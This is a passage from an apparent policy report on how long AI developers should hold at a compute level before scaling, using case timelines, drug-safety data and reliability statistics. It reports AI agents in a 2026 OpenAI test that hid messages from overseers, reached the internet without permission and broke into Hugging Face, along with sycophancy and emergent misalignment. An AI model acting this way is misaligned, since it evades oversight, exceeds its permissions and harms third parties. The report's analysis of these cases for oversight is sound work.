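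Gould and Bostock's estimates also suggest that the first days of waiting gain more time than later ones. The first 14 days gain 37 days, or about 2.6 per day of waiting, and the next 46 gain another 89, or about 1.9 per day. The total for a 60-day wait is 126 days, about a third of a year, but Amodei wrote in his first essay of gaining a year or two. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals in their current form would not gain that much time. They do not address whether a year or two would be enough.

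Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, published similar estimates a day earlier for two milestones: AI that matches the best human researchers, and so fully automates AI research, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, maintained throughout takeoff, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians of wide distributions. The estimates for the longer wait rest on what Lifland calls a generous assumption, that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. A law that covered only significantly more capable models would probably cause a shorter delay.

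Lifland's figures agree well with Gould and Bostock's, but both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling and share its assumptions. ronbodkin, who built a variant of the model, describes two of these assumptions in *AI Takeoff* (2026). One is that computing power grows by about 180 per cent a year regardless of AI progress, so a waiting period does not change hardware growth in the model. The other is that AI rapidly gets better at judging which experiments are worth running, by three standard deviations for every year of progress at the 2025 pace.

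In the variant, AI improves only a sixth as fast at one part of that judgement, recognising whether a better experimental score will translate into real-world usefulness. The author assumes this because such usefulness is hard to measure and often shows up only in deployment, so AI gets less feedback to learn from. AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks then arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 at the original rate of improvement. One uncertain assumption therefore moves the forecast by 20 months, nearly five times the effect of a 60-day wait. The estimates support a delay of months rather than years more strongly than they support any particular number of days.

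More surprisingly, Lifland estimates that postponing Anthropic's pretraining run by six weeks, without stopping other research, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. This is compatible with Amodei's description of the same six weeks as very substantial, which refers to Anthropic's place in the race, because a company can lose valuable time to its competitors while hardly changing when dangerous systems arrive. If Lifland is roughly right, short dwell times that hold up only training would also gain little while research on methods continues at full speed.

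### A longer wait, a cap on research or a pause

The AI Futures Project supports Amodei's waiting period but wants a longer one. Eli Lifland, a member of the project, considers even the 14-day version worthwhile, partly as practice in using the technique. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), he and fellow member Romeo Dean compare waits with a limit on the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. Unlike a compute cap, this limit doesn't restrict any single training run. They judge it to be about as good as a wait or slightly better. It slows progress immediately, while a wait has more of its effect in the long term. Political feasibility aside, they would use both.

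Their deeper disagreement with Amodei is about how much time is needed. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small, and that companies should slow down enough to make those choices well. He rejects stopping or pausing development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and that the technology promises great benefits. He also believes that AI can be built safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

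Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. The American lead over China is far shorter than the slowdown he thinks is needed, so he concludes that the slowdown would probably have to be international. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a deal such as Plan A. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind.

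The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also doubts the premise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. But he complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work and moderate caution will be enough for future systems. The value of a wait depends heavily on whether they will be. Four months could make a real difference to a company that knows which tests to run and which security holes to close, but would do much less for researchers who still have to discover how to align a superintelligent system.

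### What a company can do with the time

Testing is the most obvious use of a wait. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of published testing periods, cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. That is four weeks, twice Anthropic's 14 days and nearly three times Wang's opening 10 days. A 60-day wait would leave another month to fix what the tests found. METR spent three weeks evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, a week longer than a 14-day wait would have allowed.

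Companies can also use the time to improve security. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic moved staff into security and monitoring during its pretraining delay, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. During a waiting period, unlike a delay before training, companies would be doing this work when there is already a new model to steal. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that merely storing a powerful model's weights could pose an unacceptable risk of theft.

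A wait also doesn't prevent accidents during testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while they were taking a test. Wang's rule and Anthropic's both expressly permit safety testing during the wait, so longer waits might mean more hours of testing. To prevent such accidents, companies would need to secure the test environment before the wait began.

Experience of public use is harder to get. In the invented ladder described earlier, a developer finished a model on 1 April, tested it, and released it on 1 May. The table shows how much public use each wait would allow before that model could contribute to AI research, assuming the developer filed the model's fingerprint on the day training ended.

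| Waiting period | Model may join AI research from | Public use by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days (Wang's starting point) | 11 April | None |
| 14 days (Anthropic's commitment) | 15 April | None |
| 60 days (Amodei's lower figure) | 31 May | 30 days |
| 90 days (Amodei's upper figure) | 30 June | 60 days |
| Nine months (AI Futures Project) | 1 January | 8 months |

Only the nine-month rule gives the public a long time to use a model before the next compute step, and only if the company releases the model promptly. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm. During that pause, the company could complete a waiting period of any length without learning anything from the general public's use of the model.

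*Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a public release unless the company also delays development and internal deployment. Otherwise the company keeps using and improving a model that outsiders cannot examine. A waiting period of several months, combined with an early public release, would give outsiders time to examine the model before the next training run, but the run could go ahead regardless of what they found.

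## How long have problems in released AI systems taken to surface?

An observation period is useful only if problems come to light before it ends. That depends partly on latency, the time between the use that causes a harm and when anyone can see it. It also depends on reporting lag, the further time before the people who decide on the next step hear about it. Developers have rarely set out to watch one size of model in public use before releasing a larger one, but OpenAI did so in 2019 with the language model GPT-2.

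### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 could write several paragraphs of fluent English, which was unusual at the time. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but published only the smallest version, fearing that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released the larger versions over the next nine months.

| Release | Parameters | Increase over the previous size |
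|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 2.9 times |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 2.2 times |
| November 2019 | 1,558 million | 2.0 times |

All four versions were trained on the same collection of web pages, so training compute probably rose by similar factors. The steps were a little smaller than the tripling in the invented ladder, and each gap lasted about three months. But OpenAI had trained all four before it published the first, so it was delaying the release of finished models while its own compute level did not change. It also settled on the stages late, announcing them only in May, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

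OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) says the gaps were for weighing risks and benefits as the models grew. Four outside institutions helped. As OpenAI described the work in August 2019, Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how terrorists and extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon built tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after someone fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples).

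By August the Cornell researchers had found that 72 per cent of readers in one group judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI wrote that results like these made it more cautious. But readers gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The small difference between the two largest versions made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest.

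That is the trial's clearest example of a finding that affected the next step. The researchers could make the comparison because the largest model already existed and OpenAI had let them use it. During a holding period between compute steps, the next model would not exist yet, so a regulator would have to guess its score from those of smaller models.

The Middlebury team fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 per cent of the largest model's output, but the company had estimated that a usable detector would need 99.9 per cent or more. In August OpenAI had said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plans, but neither did. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", conceded that it could not be aware of every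 threat, and released the full model.

Critics doubted that the delay had achieved much. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as large as the one OpenAI was still withholding. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quoted Vanya Cohen, who had recreated the model as a recent graduate, arguing that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the work was too easy to copy for a staged release to help much in this case, but saw value in the precedent. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which included OpenAI as a member, called the staged release a useful experiment because it had got researchers to debate when to publish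 risky work.

It did not set a standard interval for later developers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years, so three months is towards the short end. According to the same paper, Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, offering it as an online service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

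### A flattering update

The fastest discovery among the later cases took about two days. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints that it was supporting delusions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had recognised a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

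OpenAI had tested the update before release, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company went ahead. The update did well in automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of real users, who liked it, and the company gave their approval more weight than the testers' unease.

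The update had probably become sycophantic partly because OpenAI had begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company then judged the update partly by similar ratings in that trial with real users. People who enjoy flattery will rate it highly, so a longer observation period with the same measure might have produced only more approval. The problem became obvious when many more people used the model and described in their own words what it had said to them.

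The update also shows that a model can become riskier without any rise in the compute cap. By then, GPT-4o had been in use for more than eleven months, and OpenAI had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. If a regulator had monitored the model for its first 90 days and found nothing wrong, that finding would have been about a model that behaved differently from the one people were using the following April.

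### Harms that became public through lawsuits and threat reports

Harm to vulnerable users has taken much longer to become public. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his suicide that April. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, and his parents allege that GPT-4o became his confidant and encouraged him. OpenAI has denied in court that ChatGPT caused his death. If the family's account is right, the harm came about seven months after he started using ChatGPT, and the public learned of it more than four months after that. OpenAI introduced parental controls at the end of September 2025, over 16 months after releasing GPT-4o.

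An earlier case took longer still. Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, opened to the public in September 2022. A 14-year-old in Florida who had used it heavily died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother sued that October. The company did not announce until October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

Courts have not settled what caused either death, so the dates show how long serious allegations took to emerge. In both cases the company had the conversations all along, but a family had to find them and go to court before outsiders could examine them. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, which would be more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This does not mean that ChatGPT harmed them, but OpenAI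 could presumably have produced a similar count much earlier if required to.

Misuse by skilled attackers can surface sooner, because AI companies look for it and publish what they find in threat reports. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations and had got into a few of them. Anthropic detected the campaign about four months after Claude Code became generally available in May. It spent some ten days banning accounts and warning victims, and told the public on 13 November. A regulator entitled to prompt incident reports would have known nearly two months before the public.

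### Research on models already in use

Some findings concern a model's general properties and harm nobody in particular when they appear. Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics or people. When the researchers then asked the model selected open questions unrelated to programming, about 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

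The finding appeared in February 2025, nine months after GPT-4o's release. OpenAI had opened the model to outside fine-tuning only in August 2024, so researchers needed about six months once they could run the experiment. An observation period does little for this kind of research if outsiders can only chat with the model. In June 2025, OpenAI's researchers reported that further training on a few hundred good examples largely undid the damage.

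GPT-2 had memorised personal data from its training text before OpenAI began the model's nine-month staged release, but the findings OpenAI listed at the end of that release did not mention this. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues (2020) got the largest version to reproduce more than 600 memorised passages, some of which contained people's names, telephone numbers and email addresses. The paper appeared in December 2020, 13 months after the full release. By then anyone could download the weights, and OpenAI could not recall them.

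### The July 2026 incident

The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal test, and OpenAI (2026) said the more capable of the two models involved was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

The first signs appeared two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a shared software store on 12 May, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. The agents came to use the store as a message board. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue.

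In early July the agents' activity brought the software store down. The security team rebuilt it and removed the access the agents had gained, but the people in charge did not know about the message board or understand what the agents had been doing. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet. They entered Hugging Face's systems a few days later. On 16 July Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected the two events the next day.

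OpenAI thus took 69 days from the first stray note to understand what was happening, and about eight weeks from when its own staff first saw something odd. Most of the delay came from slow reporting inside the company. More time would have helped only if someone had passed the observations to people with the authority to stop the test.

Once OpenAI knew what to look for, it searched its training records and found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during one run. Sabin adds that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round the rules. This evidence was available during training, before there was a finished model for a waiting period to apply to.

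OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly, and Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that agents escaped again in September despite the stricter isolation, and that OpenAI paused training a second time. A hold that ended as soon as OpenAI finished its repairs could have ended before anyone learned they were inadequate.

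### What holds of different lengths would have caught

The table lists the dates. Where researchers did not record when they first noticed a problem, it gives the date by which they must have known about it.

| Problem | Release | First harm or finding | First public report | Fix | Release to public report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: fake news that readers believe | February 2019 | By August 2019 | August 2019 | None | 6 months |
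| GPT-2: memorised personal details | November 2019 (full model) | By December 2020 | December 2020 | None for the published weights | 13 months |
| Character.AI: death of a 14-year-old user | September 2022 | February 2024 | October 2024 | End of open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 | 25 months |
| GPT-4o: death of a 16-year-old user | May 2024 | April 2025 | August 2025 | Parental controls, September 2025 | 15 months |
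| GPT-4o: broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning | May 2024 | By February 2025 | February 2025 | Corrective training, June 2025 | 9 months |
| GPT-4o: sycophantic update | 24–25 April 2025 | By 27 April 2025 | Within days | Return to the old version, 28–29 April 2025 | Days |
| Claude Code: spying campaign | May 2025 | By mid-September 2025 | November 2025 | Account bans, September 2025 | 6 months |
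| OpenAI agents: escape from a test | None | May 2026 | July 2026 | Stricter isolation from July 2026, inadequate by September | Does not apply |

If a hold had begun on each release date and caught any problem that the public knew about before it ended, a 14-day hold would have caught one of the seven problems in released systems, the sycophantic update. A 90-day hold would have caught no others. A 12-month hold would have caught four, but missed both deaths and the memorised personal details. The invented ladder, with its 12-month dwell time and eight months of public use, would have caught three.

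The short holds succeed in only one case, and even that depends on when the hold starts. If it had started with GPT-4o's original release in May 2024, the 14-day and 90-day holds would have ended long before the April 2025 update, and a 12-month hold would have had about two weeks left. A regulator could restart the hold after every significant update, but with five major updates in a year, the developer might never be allowed to take the next compute step.

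A very short hold can catch problems that surface quickly, but a hold is least needed for those. OpenAI found and reversed the sycophantic update within a week, and no developer could have trained a much larger model in that time. The argument for a long hold depends on problems such as dependence on a chatbot, which take months to develop and more months to become known outside the company.

The July 2026 incident has to be timed from a different starting point. If developers had been required to hold at a compute level for 90 days from the first serious training run, and to report odd behaviour throughout, the 69 days that OpenAI needed would just have fitted within the hold. A 14-day hold starting with the first stray note would have ended on the day an agent first reached the internet.

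### Problems that nobody has found

These eight cases were chosen for comparison because they differ widely in speed, so four out of seven is not an estimate of how often a year would be enough. Even a larger collection could include only problems that someone had found, and it would be most likely to miss the slowest ones. A flaw that takes three years to surface could already be known if it were in GPT-4, but not if it were in a model released in 2026. The average delay among known problems therefore tends to be shorter than the average among all problems.

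How long a problem takes to surface can depend on whether anyone looks for it. After OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of its own past cybersecurity tests and found that its models had got into the systems of real organisations three times. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Without OpenAI's disclosure, these incidents might still be unknown, and a regulator would have assumed that there had been none.

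Outside researchers may also withhold findings. The 2021 survey *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* warns that auditors with early access to a model could fear losing that access if they publish unflattering results, and suggests that a neutral board choose who gets access during a staged release. Because of this risk of self-censorship, a year in which only the developer's chosen partners can study a model may yield fewer findings than a shorter period of open access.

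There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because companies correct many small faults within hours of release and nobody writes about them. Counting those faults would make the typical time to surface much shorter, but the problems that surfaced quickly would mostly be minor.

### How long new medicines take

Medical researchers avoid part of this difficulty by starting from a complete list of products and following all of them for years. In a 2017 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Nicholas Downing of Brigham and Women's Hospital and colleagues examined all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. They followed the medicines until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years. According to HealthDay's summary, 123 safety events occurred after approval: 3 withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings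 (the FDA's most prominent kind) and 59 safety communications. These events affected 32 per cent of the medicines, and the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

These medicines had already passed clinical trials, but most trials used to decide approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge. Trials that small and short can miss harms that are rare or slow to appear.

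Cancer drugs approved by a faster route had earlier safety actions. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 drugs approved between 2011 and 2020, 36 of which (69 per cent) later had a safety action. The median time to the first action was 2.2 years, and three-quarters of first actions came more than 1.3 years after approval. Even for these drugs, then, at most a quarter of first actions would have fallen within a 12-month hold. The 69 per cent figure is much higher than Downing's mainly because the study also counts ordinary new warnings on the label. Only 6 of the 52 drugs received a new boxed warning and 2 left the market for safety reasons, so the comparison does not establish that faster approval makes drugs more dangerous.

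Downing and colleagues found more safety events among medicines the FDA approved close to its review deadline. The link may not be causal, but it is a reason for caution about timetables like the one in "Rolling Thresholds", which requires a regulator to judge every model by 31 December.

AI differs from medicine in ways that could make problems surface either faster or slower. ChatGPT has hundreds of thousands of times as many users as a typical drug trial has patients, so a fault that is rare but immediately visible should appear much sooner. But more users do not shorten the months that one person takes to become dependent on a chatbot. Developers also keep changing their models, whereas a drug's composition stays the same while doctors monitor it. A drug's safety event is a regulator's formal decision, made some time after the first reports of harm, so the 4.2 years include official deliberation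 as well as the time the harm took to appear.

This comparison alone doesn't justify holding a compute level for 4.2 years. But if it took that long for half of the most serious problems with AI models to surface, a cap that tripled every year would by then have risen four times, to 81 times its original level.

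## How long must a level be held before a clean record means anything?

A record is clean if nobody reports a serious problem during the holding period. How much regulators can learn from it depends on exposure, meaning the amount of use in which a problem could have appeared, and on what share of the problems that occurred they would have heard about.

### The chance of seeing a rare event

Let r be the average number of harmful events per session, N the number of sessions a day and T the number of days the model has been in use. The chance that one session passes without an event is 1 − r. If an event in one session doesn't change the chance of an event in another, the chance that all NT sessions pass without one is (1 − r)^(NT). For small r this is almost exactly exp(−rNT), where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The chance of at least one event is therefore about 1 − exp(−rNT).

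This chance reaches 95 per cent when exp(−rNT) is 0.05, so rNT must be about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). The time needed is therefore T ≈ 3/(rN) days.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model causes one serious event per 100 million sessions and people start 10 million sessions a day. An event then occurs every ten days on average, but a hold would have to last about 30 days for a 95 per cent chance of at least one. A ten-day hold would give only a 63 per cent chance, because events come at random.

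The time needed grows quickly when fewer people use the model. During a waiting period without a public release, a company's own staff might run 100,000 sessions a day. At that rate, reaching the same 95 per cent chance would take 3,000 days, or more than eight years.

A single event may also look like a coincidence. If investigators would need to see three events before they suspected the model, the holding period in the example would have to increase from 30 days to 63 to give a 95 per cent chance of seeing that many.

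### What zero events rule out

The same equation gives an upper limit on the rate when no harmful event has occurred. If the true rate were 3/n per session or higher, n sessions would pass without a harmful event at most 5 per cent of the time. After n such sessions, statisticians therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/n, a result they call the rule of three. This does not mean that the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below 3/n, since that probability also depends on what was known beforehand.

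In the worked example, 30 clean days amount to 300 million sessions, so the rule puts the rate of serious events below one in 100 million per session. A rate just under that limit would still mean about 36 serious events over the next year.

Drug regulators have long used this rule. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and companies must use it to state an upper limit for the rate of a side effect that their trials did not find. A trial of 1,000 patients with no cases rules out only rates above about one in 333. Official guidance also tells companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from reports that doctors and patients send in voluntarily. An AI regulator that relied on voluntary incident reports would have the same problem, because nobody would know how many events went unreported.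 For any record with no events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked, how many people they studied and for how long.

### Missed and delayed events

Let q be the share of events that someone recognises and reports, and L the latency in days. Regulators then receive an average of qrN reports a day, starting after L days. The time needed for a 95 per cent chance of at least one report becomes T ≈ L + 3/(qrN).

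If people recognise and report only one event in ten, the 30 days in the example become 300. A fixed delay of 60 days brings the total to 360. The table gives the chance that regulators have heard of at least one event by a given day.

| Days since release | Every event reported at once | One in ten reported | One in ten reported, after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 75% | 13% | 0% |
| 30 | 95% | 26% | 0% |
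| 90 | Over 99.9% | 59% | 26% |
| 245 | Over 99.9% | 91% | 84% |
| 360 | Over 99.9% | 97% | 95% |

The next level of the invented ladder opens 245 days after the model's release on 1 May. By then, there would be an 84 per cent chance that regulators had heard about the problem. That chance would not reach 95 per cent until late April, when companies might already have finished training models three times as large.

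Better reporting would help more than a longer hold here. If people reported half of all events instead of a tenth, the required hold would fall from 360 days to 120. A regulator who doesn't know the reporting rate, q, could estimate it by having people examine a random sample of sessions and checking what share of the events they find had been reported.

### Harms that more users do not reveal sooner

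Extra users shorten only part of the wait. With a hundred times as many sessions a day, the 300 days in the example would shrink to three, but the 60 days of latency would remain however many people used the model.

Suppose that dependence on a chatbot leads to serious harm only after 300 days of daily conversation. If the developer releases the model on 1 May, the first case cannot occur before 25 February of the following year. On 1 January the record would be clean whether the model had ten thousand users or a billion. If it had 10 million daily users, 100,000 of them could be eight weeks from serious harm on that date.

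The detection formula fails for harms that develop over prolonged use because it treats all sessions as interchangeable. A thousand people who each use a model for one day add up to a thousand days of use, but they don't show what happens to one person after a thousand days. To detect these harms, regulators have to follow the same users over time, and the hold has to last longer than the harm takes to develop.

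### Even odds after a failure-free period

Engineers faced a similar problem when they began to rely on software to control aircraft and nuclear reactors. Civil aircraft often had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that after a system has run for a time T without failing, an observer with no other knowledge should give only even odds that it will run for another T without failing.

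They assumed that failures occur at random at a constant but unknown rate, λ, and that the observer starts by considering every value of λ equally likely. The chance of T days without a failure is exp(−λT), so a clean record makes lower rates more believable. Weighting each rate by this chance and averaging gives a chance of T/(T + t) that the system will run for a further t days without failure, which is one half when t equals T.

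On the invented ladder, 245 clean days would give an 89 per cent chance of another 30 clean days and a 40 per cent chance of another clean year. Regulators would need 19 clean years to be 95 per cent sure of another. These figures are compatible with the rule of three, which allows a rate as high as three events in a period as long as the one already observed.

The result depends on the starting assumption, which Littlewood and Strigini admit is rather unrealistic. That assumption treats a rate between 100 and 101 failures a day as just as likely as a rate between zero and one. Another common choice weights each rate λ in proportion to 1/√λ, which makes the chance of going another T without a failure about 71 per cent. "About even" is therefore a fair summary for an observer who knows very little, but it doesn't hold for software in general.

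An observer with strong evidence from elsewhere can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from the other evidence. In one example, an observer wants at least even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, after a failure-free test of only a thousand hours. With one plausible-looking set of starting beliefs, the observer must give the system a 46 per cent chance before the test, and the clean test raises it only to 50 per cent. A holding period without incidents would likewise do little to settle a dispute between people who started with very different views of the danger.

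Littlewood and Strigini also discuss an argument similar to the one for raising compute in steps. Engineers could make a series of small improvements to a product, with each version "left in operation long enough to yield a convincing statistical record". This can work when a new version changes one well-understood part. They warn that a change to complex software can introduce new faults, and that some large systems eventually reach a point where a repair is as likely to make them worse as better. A larger AI model is usually a newly trained system, so an earlier model's record may not apply to it at all.

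*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) returned to the subject after faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. It stood by the basic message of the earlier work, but denied that the work had set any fixed numerical limit on what testing could establish. As tests grow longer, it said, doubt shifts to whether the test conditions are right and whether the checking system would notice a failure. In the worked example, that doubt is about q.

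### When developers repair each fault they find

A dwell time also gives developers a chance to repair the faults they find. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) showed in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* that if a program starts with F faults, its average failure rate after time T is at most F/(eT). They write N for the number of faults, but this report already uses N for daily sessions.

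The derivation starts with a single fault that causes failures at a rate λ. Developers will probably find and remove the fault early if it causes failures often. A fault that causes them very rarely will probably survive, but it does little damage. The chance that a fault survives to time T is exp(−λT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is λ × exp(−λT). This is largest when λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT), so F such faults contribute at most F/(eT) in total, which is the bound.

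The bound limits the expected failure rate, so the actual rate can be higher. Bishop and Bloomfield explain in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002) that a fault with the worst possible rate has a 37 per cent chance of surviving to time T. If it survives, the program fails at a rate of 1/T, about 2.7 times the bound.

The bound assumes that each fault causes failures at a constant rate, that failures from different faults do not overlap, and that developers notice a fault the first time it causes a failure and remove it at once without affecting the others. If developers correct a fault only after it has caused d failures, the bound becomes Fd/(eT).

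Suppose a model has ten serious faults when it is released. After 245 days, the bound is one failure every 67 days on average. After a year it is one every 99 days, and reaching one a year would take 3.7 years. If developers recognised only one failure in ten, so that d was 10, it would take 37 years. The number of users does not affect these figures. Ten times as many sessions a day would make the bound on failures per session ten times lower, but there would be ten times as many sessions.

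Even outside the worst case, later repairs tend to improve reliability less than earlier ones. In test data from a military-style command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures only 3.7 times as long. They also cite a study of large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running time. An AI company can accumulate that much running time in a year by running 5,000 copies of a model, but this only helps reveal faults that do not depend on how long one person uses the model.

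Littlewood and Strigini's result applies to a program that nobody changes during the clean period, while Bishop and Bloomfield's applies to one that developers keep repairing. For a program with a single fault, Bishop and Bloomfield calculate at least a 75 per cent chance of surviving another T, compared with Littlewood and Strigini's 50 per cent. With five faults, that minimum falls to 24 per cent. Bishop and Bloomfield's method is therefore more reassuring only if there is good reason to think the program has very few faults.

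It is unclear what counts as one fault in an AI model. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) reports that existing catalogues sort language models' failures into roughly 8 to 20 types. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) groups the failures in about 5,000 sessions with coding agents into 538 categories. Most of these failures are not serious harms, but using 538 instead of 8 in the bound makes it about 67 times as high.

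### Where AI breaks the assumptions

People keep finding new uses for AI models, so a failure rate measured in the first months may not last. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, gives an example of a program with two branches. Testers run one branch 99 per cent of the time, but customers later use both equally. The bound on the failure rate then becomes 17 times worse. After such a shift, 245 days of earlier use would support a bound no better than the one from 14 days of use in the new pattern. Bishop also shows field data from a telephone switch that suddenly became less reliable after about five weeks of use, possibly when trials gave way to full service. In AI, a comparable shift could occur when customers who had only chatted with a model connected it to their email and bank accounts.

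Developers also change the model itself, and an update can repair one fault and create another. Littlewood and Strigini think the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time afterwards. GPT-4o's five major updates came about every two months on average. If a harm takes 60 days to become visible, OpenAI would have replaced each version at about the time its first cases appeared.

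Attackers make r hard to interpret because they deliberately search for rare failures. Suppose ordinary users would find a way around a model's safeguards by chance once in 10 billion sessions, or once every 1,000 days in the worked example. An attacker who found it with automated searches could use it thousands of times the next day and publish it. Months of ordinary use would have given no warning, so regulators would also need to know how hard skilled people had tried to break the model.

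Harmful events may also share a cause. Suppose the model in the example still causes one event per 100 million sessions on average, but the events come in groups of 100, perhaps because one attacker targets many organisations or one faulty software tool misleads many agents. A group then occurs once every 1,000 days on average, and the level must be held for 3,000 days instead of 30 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. The formula requires sessions to be independent, but those of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not, because the agents had been exchanging messages.

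### Recent attempts to apply such bounds to AI

Researchers have begun to adapt these methods to AI systems, mostly for tests before release. Li and colleagues estimate how likely the next session is to show a kind of failure that nobody has seen before. Ecologists ask a similar question when they want to know whether the next animal they record will belong to a species they have not yet recorded. The classic estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is the share of observations whose type has appeared exactly once.

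A developer who recalculates such an estimate every day and stops testing on the first good day may have stopped during a lucky streak. The new method allows for this by giving an upper limit that holds, with 95 per cent confidence, at every point in the testing at once. A regulator watching a model throughout a dwell time would need the same protection. With the coding-agent data, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that fewer than one session in ten would contain a new kind of failure, because new kinds kept turning up. If no failures had occurred, the rule of three would have needed only about 30 sessions.

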